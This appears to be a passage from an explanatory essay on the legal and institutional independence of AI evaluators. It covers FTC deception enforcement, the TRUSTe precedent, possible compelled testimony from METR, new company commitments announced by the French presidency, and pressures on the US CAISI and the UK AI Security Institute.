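For a first deception, the FTC usually gets an order to stop rather than a fine, and the large penalties come if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. This is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. It also depends on the agency's willingness to act, and its chairman is reportedly suspicious of the labs' safety campaign. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws, as California has done against OpenAI.

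Auditors can be guilty of deception too. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which certified companies' privacy practices, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. It also said TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. A commercial AI evaluator that exaggerated its access or independence would risk the same accusation of deception. A genuine nonprofit mostly falls outside the FTC's power to bring deception cases, but the agency can still demand its documents and testimony.

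That power could soon matter to evaluators. The FTC began an inquiry into leading AI companies in 2026 and, according to some reports, also seeks testimony from METR. If so, an evaluator could be legally compelled to reveal what a developer had told it in confidence. Financial auditors have long faced this possibility, and such disclosure would help the public if the evaluator held the only evidence of a broken promise. But developers might respond by showing evaluators less. To avoid surprising either side, contracts should state from the start that a confidentiality clause does not cover answers to a lawful government demand. An inquiry could also put pressure on evaluators if officials regard them as part of the labs' campaign.

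Companies are still making new public promises. On 9 November 2026, the French presidency announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed commitments to support independent assessments and ways to interrupt a model's operation, according to Libnanews (2026). Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would collect non-sensitive results. The announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

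### Are the government's own testers independent?

The US testing body CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

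The evidence for the new reporting line is not firm, because the two officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The centre's other problems are clearer. It has no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days in April and the next resigned within months. It has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those reports, outsiders cannot check the centre's findings, even if nobody has altered them.

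The centre gets $10 million a year, a seventh of what METR recently raised in six months. It is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and it serves a president who wants the country to dominate AI. Under the accountants' code, this is an intimidation threat, because pressure from the government that runs the centre could keep it from judging objectively.

The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. A similar arrangement for the testing centre would stop the White House from replacing its director over an unwelcome report, though Congress could still cut the centre's budget.

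Britain's AI Security Institute is in a stronger position than its American counterpart, with a budget about eight times as large. But it is part of a government department, and no statute guarantees its existence or its right to publish. That department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their products in public services. The institute probably has less reason than an American agency to go easy on an American developer, but Google DeepMind is based in London, and a damaging report on one of its models would be a much harder test of the institute's independence.
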